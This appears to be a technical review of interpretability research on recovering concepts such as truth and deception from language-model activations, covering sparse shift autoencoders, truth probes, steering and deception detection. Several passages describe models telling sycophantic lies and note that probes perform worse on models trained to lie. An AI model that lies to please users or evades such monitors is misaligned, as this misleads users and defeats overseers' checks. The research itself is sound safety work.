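| {1}, {2}, {3} | Harm, role-play | Deception, role-play | Deception, harm | Holds |

Let each set of braces list the concepts that change between the two texts in a pair, with deception as concept 1 and role-play as concept 3. The pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet the condition, even though none of them changes only one concept. If the pairs are {1, 3}, {2} and {1}, two of them change a single concept, but the collection fails because role-play never changes without deception. Adding lies told outside role-play is therefore not enough, and the researcher also needs pairs in which role-play changes and deception doesn't.

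### Why mixing concepts makes shifts less sparse

In a dataset with equal numbers of {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} pairs, every pair changes two concepts, so β is 2. An encoder could output the change in deception plus the change in role-play as its first number, and the changes in harm and in role-play as its other two. In {1, 2} and {1, 3} pairs, two of the three numbers are nonzero. In {2, 3} pairs, all three are nonzero because the change in role-play also affects the first number. The average is 7/3, or about 2.33, so this encoder exceeds the limit.

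With equal numbers of {1, 3} and {2} pairs, the same mixture has an average of 1.5, the same as the true concepts. This is because role-play never changes without deception, so the first number is nonzero exactly when deception changes. In the matching decoder, the deception vector is correct, but the role-play vector also subtracts one unit of deception. Adding {1} pairs doesn't rule this solution out either. A researcher who used the first number as a deception monitor would also get false alarms from honest role-play.

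The general proof, which Joshi and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Lachapelle and others, uses the same counting:

1. Because the shifts are continuous, changes in two concepts almost never cancel exactly. So a learned number is nonzero whenever any concept that it responds to changes.
2. The mixture is invertible, so we can match each learned number to a different concept that it responds to. It is then nonzero at least as often as that concept changes.
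3. The limit β allows no excess over the true average, so a learned number can't respond to any concept that sometimes changes while its own concept stays fixed.
4. Under support variability, this rules out every other concept.

The argument fails at its first step if the shifts are not continuous. Suppose that in the {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} pairs, every concept that changes rises by exactly 1. There are then only three shifts, (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and the SSAE can give each one its own decoder column. Each pair needs only one nonzero number, which is below the limit of 2, but every column blends two concepts.

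### Filtered datasets instead of pairs

Researchers may find it easier to collect whole datasets than matched pairs. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) start from a base dataset and several filtered versions of it, each favouring texts with particular levels of one or more concepts. They prove that n + 2 datasets, including the base, are typically enough to recover n concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift, regardless of how many other factors shape the data. For data with 1,000 underlying factors, seven datasets would typically be enough to recover five concepts, whereas most earlier theory would have required about 1,000.

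Their diversity assumption closely resembles support variability. For any two concepts, some dataset must be filtered on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first. For deception (1), harm (2) and role-play (3), the five datasets could be the base and versions filtered on {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, provided that the levels they favour also differ. Again, no dataset isolates a concept, and the method does not require knowing which concepts each filter used.

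If deception and role-play are correlated in the base data, a filter for deception also lets through more role-play. The theorem allows for this because it compares each filtered dataset with the base, and the filter over-represents a text only according to how deceptive it is. But annotators would have to judge deception itself. If they took a role-play instruction as a sign of deception, the filter would select for both.

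The theorem covers any smooth, invertible relation between the concepts and the data, so it doesn't assume linear activations. The method learns a new representation in which the concepts are linear. Rajendran and colleagues tested this only on artificial data with two to four concepts. Their experiment on a language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, used labelled pairs of true and false answers for a single concept, truthfulness, so it did not test the n + 2 result. Steering with the average difference raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 25.7% to 28.8%. Giving more weight to pairs that resembled the question raised it to 29.5% but disturbed the model's other predictions more.

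Rajendran and colleagues argue that the average difference works because changes in other concepts cancel out over a diverse set of pairs. These changes cancel only if the other concepts rise about as often as they fall. In the con-man texts, role-play rises every time deception does, so averaging doesn't remove it.

### Where the linearity could come from

Joshi and colleagues assume that activations are linear in the concepts, whereas *I Predict Therefore I Am* derives approximate linearity from next-token prediction and allows the concepts to depend on each other in any way. Its formula resembles the later one by Liu and colleagues, f(x) ≈ A c(x) + b, but uses the log-probability of every possible combination of concept values, which makes 32 entries for five yes-or-no concepts. The later formula needs only ten, two for each concept, and in a simulation ten dimensions were enough for linear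 classification.

Pairs that differ in a single yes-or-no concept should therefore all give differences along the same line. *I Predict Therefore I Am* tests a related prediction in Llama 2 and Pythia models, using the same 27 word-pair concepts as the later study. If the theory is right, the probe for each concept should line up with that concept's activation difference and not with the others, and the results were close to this. However, the test used word pairs that already isolated each concept. Without such pairs, a researcher needs another way to find the columns of A, such as an SSAE whose assumptions hold.

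### What the mean correlation coefficient measures

Researchers commonly use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to test whether a method has recovered known concepts. They pair each labelled concept with a different learned variable, choosing the pairs that maximize the total absolute correlation, and then average the absolute correlations. An MCC of 1 means the method recovered the concepts perfectly, up to their order and scale.

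Lower values are difficult to interpret. Suppose that two concepts vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ. A learned number that is simply their sum then has a correlation with each of them of

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

This is 0.71 if the concepts are independent and 0.97 if ρ is 0.9. So when deception and role-play usually occur together, a measure that blends the two can look almost like a measure of deception alone. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the concepts become perfectly correlated.

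Chance also raises the MCC when there are many learned numbers and few examples, because some number will correlate with each concept by accident. In simulations, *Who Guards the Guardians?* finds that the MCC is clearly inflated once there is more than about one learned number for every ten examples. With one for every two examples, noise scored as high as 0.83. For m learned numbers and n examples, noise scores very roughly √(2 log m / n).

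In the SSAE experiments, the synthetic datasets had about 100 to 200 pairs each, and each SSAE's list of learned numbers was as long as the model's activation vector, which has more than 2,000 entries for Gemma-2-2B. By the rough formula, noise alone would give a score of around 0.3 to 0.4. The public SAEs in the comparison had even longer lists, so this inflation can't explain why an SSAE would beat them.

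### How well SSAEs recovered concepts

Joshi and colleagues trained SSAEs on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B. They compared the SSAEs with several kinds of SAE, including GemmaScope, a public collection trained on much more text, and with linear probes that had access to the labels. The synthetic datasets consist of word pairs. In one dataset, the words in each pair differ in gender, language or both. For example, "brother" and "sister" differ in gender. In the dataset they call correlated, a word changes between English and either French or German.

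| Data | SSAE | GemmaScope | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, language or both (synthetic) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| French or German (synthetic, correlated) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

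The SSAE's large lead on the correlated concepts is the strongest result, but it does not test the theorem's most surprising claim, because each pair in that dataset changes only one of the two concepts. The gender-and-language dataset does include pairs that change two concepts at once, but two thirds of its pairs change only one, and the SSAE's lead over GemmaScope there is just 0.05. Neither dataset resembles {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, where every pair changes two concepts.

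The result also depends on the model. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the SSAE scored 0.71 on the correlated concepts and a public SAE scored 0.70. The SAEs that Joshi and colleagues trained scored much lower, at 0.52 to 0.55. On sycophancy in the same model, the public SAE scored 0.49 and the SSAE scored 0.43.

The SSAE has little or no advantage on the safety-related data. On refusal, it leads by 0.01, which is less than the variation between its own training runs (0.04). Its refusal score of 0.62 is lower than an equal blend of two independent concepts would get, but noise could also lower the score, so this doesn't prove that the SSAE blended concepts. TruthfulQA varies only one concept by design, so it can't test separation. Labelled probes scored higher on all four real datasets, and much higher on sycophancy and refusal. A researcher who already has labels for a concept therefore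 has little reason to use an SSAE to detect it, although a high correlation doesn't show that a probe has isolated the concept either.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested more concepts at once and varied the correlation between them. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, then made certain labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. The MCC of labelled probes began to fall after a correlation of about 0.5 but remained the highest until the correlation passed 0.9. The SSAE's score stayed level up to a correlation of 1.

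Mueller and colleagues write that the theory predicts this stability. Below a correlation of 1, the stability agrees with the theorem, which requires only that each concept sometimes changes without the other, however rarely. With limited data, though, some combinations may be too rare to learn from. At a correlation of 1, the two labels always change together, so support variability fails and the theorem offers no guarantee.

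### What SSAE vectors do when added

To test steering, Joshi and colleagues compared each learned vector with the true activation differences for new pairs that changed only one concept. SSAE vectors generally had a higher cosine similarity to these differences than SAE vectors did, especially on the two datasets with two varying concepts. A French vector learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, while SAE vectors did no better there than simple baselines. In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity was highest at the last layer, where the theoretical case for linearity is stronger, but it was almost as high around layers 13 to 15.

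These tests measure how well a vector matches the intended change, but not its other effects on the output. Mueller and colleagues measured these side effects by steering with the best learned feature for each concept and using probes at the final layer to detect which concepts changed. They defined selectivity as the change in the target concept divided by the total change in the values of the other concepts. SSAE features had an average selectivity of 0.29 to 0.50, depending on the model and the correlation, so the combined side effects were roughly two to three times as large as the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine other values, such as past tense or fantasy, so each side effect was usually smaller than the intended effect. TopK, one type of ordinary SAE, was more selective, at 0.45 to 0.84.

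The side effects were predictable, since steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But this additivity doesn't make a feature selective, because the effects of two features can add up even when each feature changes several concepts.

Sample outputs from Joshi and colleagues show how hard it can be to trace a side effect to its cause. They steered Gemma-2-2B with a gender vector, which produced more female pronouns as intended. One prompt began with the CEO of a tech startup making an announcement. In the three samples without steering, the CEO announced a shutdown, job cuts and a new vision for health care. In nine of the twelve steered samples, the CEO was leaving the job. The vector may contain more than gender, but "announced her" also leads naturally to "resignation", so even a pure gender vector could have this effect. The theorem guarantees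 at most that a vector changes one concept in the activation, and each word the model then writes can bring in other concepts.

### Safety concepts against the assumptions

Whether each concept has its own direction (injectivity) depends on the training corpus. If the model represents deception and role-play with the same direction, no set of paired texts can separate them.

Injectivity also limits how varied the pairs should be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers could pair texts from a dataset at random, although their tests used existing contrastive pairs. Random pairing would help with support variability, since almost any combination of concepts could change. But nearly every concept would then be a varying concept, and a model with 4,096 dimensions may not have a separate dimension for each. Pairs that share most of their content, such as two versions of the same email, limit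 the number of varying concepts.

Support variability depends on how the model's activations change, which may differ from what a writer intended. If activations hold log-probabilities of concepts, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* suggests, an instruction to play a role could raise the model's estimate that the text is deceptive, even if every statement in it is honest. A pair of texts meant to vary only role-play would then vary that estimate too. The writer would have to make the honesty obvious enough to keep the estimate the same in both texts.

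Some concepts can't change alone because of what they mean. *Who Guards the Guardians?* gives the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance, so the voltage can't change while the other two stay fixed. Lies have a similar structure. Suppose a seller says a car is safe or unsafe, and believes it is safe or unsafe. The statement is a lie exactly when the claim and the belief differ. Moving from one case to another always changes exactly two of the three concepts (claim, belief and lie), and it can be any two. So support variability holds, as it does for {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}.

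Continuity fails because each of these concepts is either present or absent. There are four kinds of seller and therefore twelve possible shifts between them. If all twelve are equally common, a list of the true changes has two nonzero numbers per pair. An SSAE can reduce this to an average of 1.5 by taking the seller who honestly calls the car unsafe as a starting point and learning one direction towards each of the other three kinds. It then has one direction for sellers who falsely call the car safe and another for sellers who falsely call it unsafe, but none for lying in general.

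Continuous log-probabilities might reduce this problem, because a model's confidence that a statement is a lie can vary between texts. The theorem could then apply even though a statement either is a lie or is not. But if that confidence varied only slightly, the blended directions would still reconstruct the shifts almost perfectly, and real training might learn them because it never reaches zero error.

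The theorem also assumes that the SSAE has exactly as many learned numbers as there are varying concepts, but nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text. When Joshi and colleagues used the correct number, the MCC was 0.99 on the synthetic datasets and 0.93 on TruthfulQA. With more learned numbers than concepts, the MCC fell to between 0.69 and 0.76, yet the steering vectors matched the true activation differences better. They say it is unclear whether the concepts had become more entangled. Some concepts may have been split across several numbers, which would lower the MCC because it counts only one number per concept. Mueller and colleagues saw such splitting in their SAEs, which generally needed about ten features to recover a concept as well as possible.

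The right value of β is also unknown, because it depends on how many concepts change in an average pair. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the total size of the learned numbers, which is easier to optimise than their count. To choose the limit, they train several SSAEs from different random starts and prefer settings that give similar results across runs. This needs no labels, but, as with ordinary SAEs, all the runs could learn the same blend of concepts.

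## Whether varied examples yield one truth direction

Truth is a good test of what varied examples can do, because researchers can write thousands of plainly true and false statements on any topic and in many grammatical forms. Ravfogel and colleagues showed how a truth direction can form during training, but most of the experiments below start with a trained model and vary the examples used to find the direction. With enough variety, researchers find a direction that works for many kinds of truth. However, the same model has several such directions, and in a direct comparison, a general one steered the model less well than narrower ones.

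A truth probe may miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false.

### Why early probes failed on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about several topics and found that the probes also worked on a topic left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes, which were small nonlinear neural networks, for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. When scientific facts were the topic left out, the probes were right 81–83% of the time. On negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

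Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training set but not elsewhere. The earlier below-chance scores support this conclusion well, but the second experiment is weaker evidence because negated statements still made up only about 3% of the enlarged training set.

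Marks and Tegmark had more success later that year with linear probes on Llama 2 models. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and made separate datasets of opposite statements, such as negated city statements. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes fitted on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were over 95% accurate on claims about what Spanish words mean. Adding opposites to the data used to fit the probes improved their accuracy on other datasets. Negated city statements mainly helped with other negated statements, but adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped on datasets that resemble neither.

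Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were just detecting plausible text. For ordinary city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes fitted to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where likely text was often false, so truth probes must use something other than probability.

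All the statements in the experiment were simple and uncontroversial, so it can't distinguish truth from what most people believe. Separating them would require an extraction set that includes true statements few people believe and false statements many people believe.

### One direction for truth and another for negation

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

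h = m + τ t_G + τp t_P

where m is an average activation. The general truth direction t_G works the same way for both kinds of statement, while the polarity direction t_P reverses when the statement contains "not".

The product τp is 1 for true affirmative statements and for false negated ones. For statements about cities, these are exactly the ones that pair a city with its own country, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". So t_P may represent an association between two terms and have little to do with truth. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a similar explanation.

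Training a probe only on affirmative statements gives the sum of the two directions, t_G + t_P. The probe's accuracy on negated statements depends on whether t_G or t_P is longer. In the table, t_G is (1, 0), t_P lies along the second axis, and there is no noise.

| Length of t_P | Truth direction, affirmative statements | Truth direction, negated statements | AUROC of the affirmative probe on negated statements |
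|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1 |

Real models seem to pass through all three cases across their layers. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

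Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how truth directions change across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe fitted on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P.

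Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth. The same extraction set can therefore give a truth probe at one layer and something like an association probe at another, and testing on more affirmative statements would not reveal the difference.

Using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem in this model, since t_P cancels and the difference of means is 2t_G. But with three affirmative statements for every negated one and a t_P of length 2, the difference of means lies along (1, 1). This direction still misclassifies every negated statement, because its dot product with (1, −2) is −1.

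Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses both directions and trained it on simple affirmative and negated statements. According to *Truth is Universal*, it was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate in more realistic scenarios where the model itself produced the lies. In those scenarios, logistic regression reached 79% and a method that needs no labels reached 73%. Bürger has since acknowledged that t_G could be a combination of other features, because nobody can test every way the data might change.

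### More datasets or more examples

Negation is only one way statements can vary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets, each with correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 types of task, from trivia questions to news summaries. They used 41 datasets from 14 tasks for fitting and the remaining eight, from the other three tasks, for testing.

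The main model was Llama 2-7B-Chat. A logistic-regression probe fitted only on TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on new questions from that dataset, but 54% of the time on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy with the difference of means fell from 77% to 51%.

| Extraction set | Logistic regression, unseen tasks | Difference of means, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA alone | 54% | 51% |
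| 41 datasets | 69% | 70% |

Most of this gain came from adding datasets. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of tasks from one to 14. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less. Ten worked about as well as 800, so about 410 varied examples in total did roughly the same job as up to 32,800. This matches the image-grid experiments, although in those the data trained the network itself.

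Missing knowledge in the model probably explains some of the errors behind the universal direction's 70% accuracy. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%, and retraining the whole model to judge answers gave 78%. The difference of means was more accurate, at 77%, in Mistral-7B, a second model of similar size.

Even using 41 datasets did not remove every cue specific to one dataset. On XSum, a set of news summaries, logistic regression scored 64% when the extraction set contained no summaries. Adding another summary dataset raised this to only 66%, but adding examples from all the test datasets, including XSum, raised it to 90%. The probe had presumably learned a pattern specific to XSum. The score for difference of means rose much less, from 76% to 78%, so that method was less likely to pick up such cues.

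The direction Liu and colleagues found also isn't a ready-made steering vector. They joined the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens, into one long vector, so the direction lies in this combined space rather than in the activations of any single layer. They left steering to future work.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

By 2025, some researchers had found that truth directions transfer broadly, while others had found almost no transfer. These findings could both be right under the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, proposed in February 2026. According to this hypothesis, a model has some truth directions that work for almost every kind of statement, some that work for only one kind, and others in between.

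The study behind the hypothesis, mainly of Llama-3.3-70B, compared five kinds of truth.

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100 | 99 is less than 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
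| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | The opposite verdict |

A language model wrote most of the statements, and the researchers filtered them by hand. The model made the false versions by adding "not", changing a number or putting in wrong information. This variety makes it harder for a probe to rely on negation alone.

The researchers also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to find its preferred answers. They then repeated each question with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its own answer to agree with the expert. In the matching honest example, the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish lies from honest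 answers just by detecting agreement. Such lies were fairly rare, at 8.5% of responses in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The other dataset contains expectation-inverted lies, where the context reverses which answers the model is expected to give. A statement can then be literally true without the speaker being honest, or the reverse.

Probes transferred well between most of the five kinds of truth. For example, a probe fitted on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But probes fitted on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, barely above chance. Probes fitted on sycophantic lies also transferred poorly to ordinary truths, scoring 0.60 on definitions. Probes also failed to transfer to expectation-inverted lies.

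A single probe fitted on all the kinds of data together did nearly as well on each kind as the best probe for that kind. So there is a direction that covers ordinary truths and both kinds of lie, even though none of the separate datasets was enough to find it. When a probe trained on one kind of data fails on another, the training examples did not single out a shared direction, but one may still exist.

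For these lies, though, the recovery came from including them in the extraction set. This is less reassuring for monitoring, where a probe may encounter lies that nobody has collected. The researchers recommend fitting probes on data that are as diverse as possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected. For instance, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that activation probes performed much worse on models trained to lie.

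### Directions that look different but give similar scores

Whether two truth directions count as different depends on how researchers compare them. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reported that probes for different tasks had nearly perpendicular weight vectors. The spectrum study also found cosine similarities close to zero, even between probes that transferred almost perfectly.

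This happens because activations vary much more along some axes than others. In the spectrum study, each activation had 8,192 numbers, but the data effectively varied in fewer than 200 dimensions. A probe's weights along the remaining axes hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the ordinary cosine.

The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weight vectors u and v, it is

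uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

For example, suppose the first number in an activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is 0.995, because both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first number.

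This measure avoids the problem that Yao, Li and Liu raised for the ordinary cosine. Stretching a coordinate doesn't change the measure, because Σ changes along with the probe weights.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between the probe under test and a probe fitted on the test domain predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with several kinds of noise, R² ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 for the Mahalanobis version and from 0.01 to 0.55 for the ordinary one.

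This close fit is partly to be expected. The probe fitted on the test domain already ranks that domain's examples in nearly the right order, so any probe whose scores correlate highly with its scores must also rank them well. The measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because computing it requires labelled examples from the new domain, and a researcher who has those could simply test the old probe on them.

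Mahalanobis similarity, the better measure, does not resolve the disagreement about transfer, because some probes fail on other tasks and their Mahalanobis similarities are also low. It does show that a low ordinary cosine similarity is not enough to infer separate concepts of truth.

### What post-training does to truth directions

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. The spectrum study compared base and chat versions of two Llama models and two Qwen models. In the base models, the probe for sycophantic lies was closer to the other truth probes than in the chat models, and probes transferred better between sycophantic lies and ordinary truths. Post-training seems to have pushed sycophantic lies and ordinary truths further apart.

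This makes the unusual format of the sycophancy questions less likely to fully explain the poor transfer, since the format was similar for both versions. The researchers suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But comparing finished models can't show whether the change causes sycophancy, results from it or merely accompanies it. In the Qwen models, the drop in similarity appeared only when the researchers put a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the drop depends partly on how they fitted the probes.

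A truth direction can remain useful after further training. Liu and colleagues applied a direction they had found in Llama 2-7B-Chat, unchanged, to a copy of the model they had retrained to judge answers. With logistic regression, the direction's accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 69% to 75%. The retraining rewarded the model for separating correct from incorrect answers, whereas ordinary post-training also rewards answers that people like. The effect of further training on a truth direction therefore probably depends on what the training rewards.

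### Several general directions in one model

The joint probe shows that a general truth direction exists, but not that there is only one. To look for others, the spectrum study used iterative nullspace projection, a procedure that repeatedly finds a direction and removes it:

1. Fit a linear probe on examples from all the domains, and scale its weight vector v to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing h with h − (v · h)v.
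3. Fit a new probe on what remains, and repeat.

After the second step, no activation has a component along v, so each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researchers extracted five general directions this way. The first was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the later ones also worked well across domains.

They then removed the general directions, followed by the directions shared by only some domains, before fitting probes on one domain at a time. These probes were accurate on their own domain but mostly close to chance on the others. The same activations therefore contain both general and highly domain-specific information about truth.

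A second method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), gave evidence of directions shared by some domains but not all. LEACE changes activations as little as possible while removing everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. The researchers erased one kind of truth at a time and fitted new probes. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred to some domains and failed completely on others. In a simple mathematical model of these results, most of the information was in directions shared by three to six domains.

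Variety in the extraction set therefore produced a general truth direction, but not a unique one. At least five perpendicular directions, and many mixtures of them, separate true from false in every domain. As in the con-man example, a researcher with varied data still needs a rule for choosing among them.

This doesn't show that the model has five separate concepts of truth. Suppose truth moves activations by (1, 1) and the second number is much noisier than the first. The best probe relies almost entirely on the first number, so its direction is close to (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves the second number, which still carries some information about truth, so the next probe has the direction (0, 1). The procedure finds two perpendicular truth directions, although truth moves activations along a single line. The researchers note that this procedure is not an ideal way to erase a concept,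 but they used it because it gives several accurate directions.

### Steering with general and specific directions

Having several general directions is not much of a problem for monitoring, since a monitor could use any of them or combine them. The choice of direction matters more for steering, because each one shifts the activations differently.

The spectrum study tested steering on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as the name of another person. The researchers measured

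log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. They compared 14 domain-specific directions with one general direction.

On average, the domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely by the same measure. These small average effects varied with the model's initial preference. When it was already most confident in the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. When it initially preferred the wrong answer, steering did almost nothing, so even the helpful directions mostly strengthened what the model already favoured and did not correct its mistakes.

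The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely and left the likelihood of the correct one almost unchanged. The general direction made both answers more likely, the wrong one more so.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the test used factual questions, which resemble the data behind many of the specific directions, while the general direction also includes variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The second is that a general direction is only a mixture of specific directions, and the model's later layers respond to the specific ones. A probe could then read the mixture accurately even though the model never uses it as a unit.

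Repeating the test on sycophantic answers would help distinguish these explanations. If the general direction worked there, the mismatch with factual questions would be the more likely cause. The directions were also probe weights, not differences of means. Sadeghi and Becker found that the most accurate probes steer truthfulness relatively weakly. That might help explain why all the effects were small, but it can't easily explain why the general direction did worse, because the specific directions were probe weights too.

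Marks and Tegmark had already found that variety has mixed effects on steering. They added the difference of means from each extraction set to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, then checked whether the model labelled the statements as true. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones.

| Extraction set | 13-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
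|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Adding negated statements about cities improved steering in both models. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements cut the steering effect by almost two thirds in the smaller model, even though it made probes more accurate on the same Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and could not explain it.

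The last row also shows why judging a direction by its effect on a single dataset can mislead. The direction from likely and unlikely text steered the model fairly well, although it was a poor truth probe overall. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish dataset, so pushing the model towards "likely" may have looked much the same as pushing it towards "true".

### Harder statements and different prompts

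Most of these datasets contain claims that a model can check by recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take several steps to check, using four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Some statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Others were equations with one to three operations.

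In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for simple facts were almost perfect by the early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and counting became accurate only in later layers. No single layer was best for every task. Comparing truth directions at one fixed layer may therefore mean using a layer where the model already represents whether factual statements are true but does not yet fully represent whether arithmetic ones are.

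Transfer also depended on the number of steps. At layer 25, a probe fitted on one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, so two very different tasks shared some truth information. But on lists of five cities, a probe fitted on lists of two scored 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on the longer lists. The model can handle two cities by checking each one, without counting. Performance fell at three cities, even for probes fitted on lists of that length.

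The model might judge a long list correctly but represent the result differently, or it might not work out the answer at all. These causes are hard to separate because Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, and the harder statements were also longer. In their transfer tests, they also fitted each probe on only one task at a time. The spectrum study showed for lies that poor transfer between separate datasets does not rule out a shared direction that joint fitting could find.

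The wording around a statement can also change the truth direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the probe directions from the two formats were almost perpendicular. Probes fitted on plain statements also lost much of their accuracy on the new prompts at some layers, so part of the difference was real. The angle alone could have been misleading, because they measured it with the ordinary cosine.

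Both the question and "Answer:" contributed to the change in direction. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction was again close to the one for plain statements. When they replaced the question with an unrelated phrase and kept "Answer:", the direction changed less than it had with the question. Only prompts that asked for a judgement clearly improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts in the Llama models. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in transfer from counting tasks. A probe trained on varied statements in a single prompt format can therefore still fail when the format changes.

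## Whether deception has one direction or several

A researcher can label a statement as true or false by checking the facts, but labeling it as deceptive requires knowing what the model was trying to do. Clear examples of deception are therefore scarce, and most come from prompts that asked for it or gave the model a fictional role. Probes fitted to different kinds of deception have different but overlapping directions, and some of the differences come from other features that accompanied the deception in each extraction set.

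### False statements and attempts to mislead

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Saying something false is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception in this sense. An actor on stage says false things without trying to fool anyone, while a seller can try to mislead a buyer by talking about a car's new tyres to draw attention away from its brakes.

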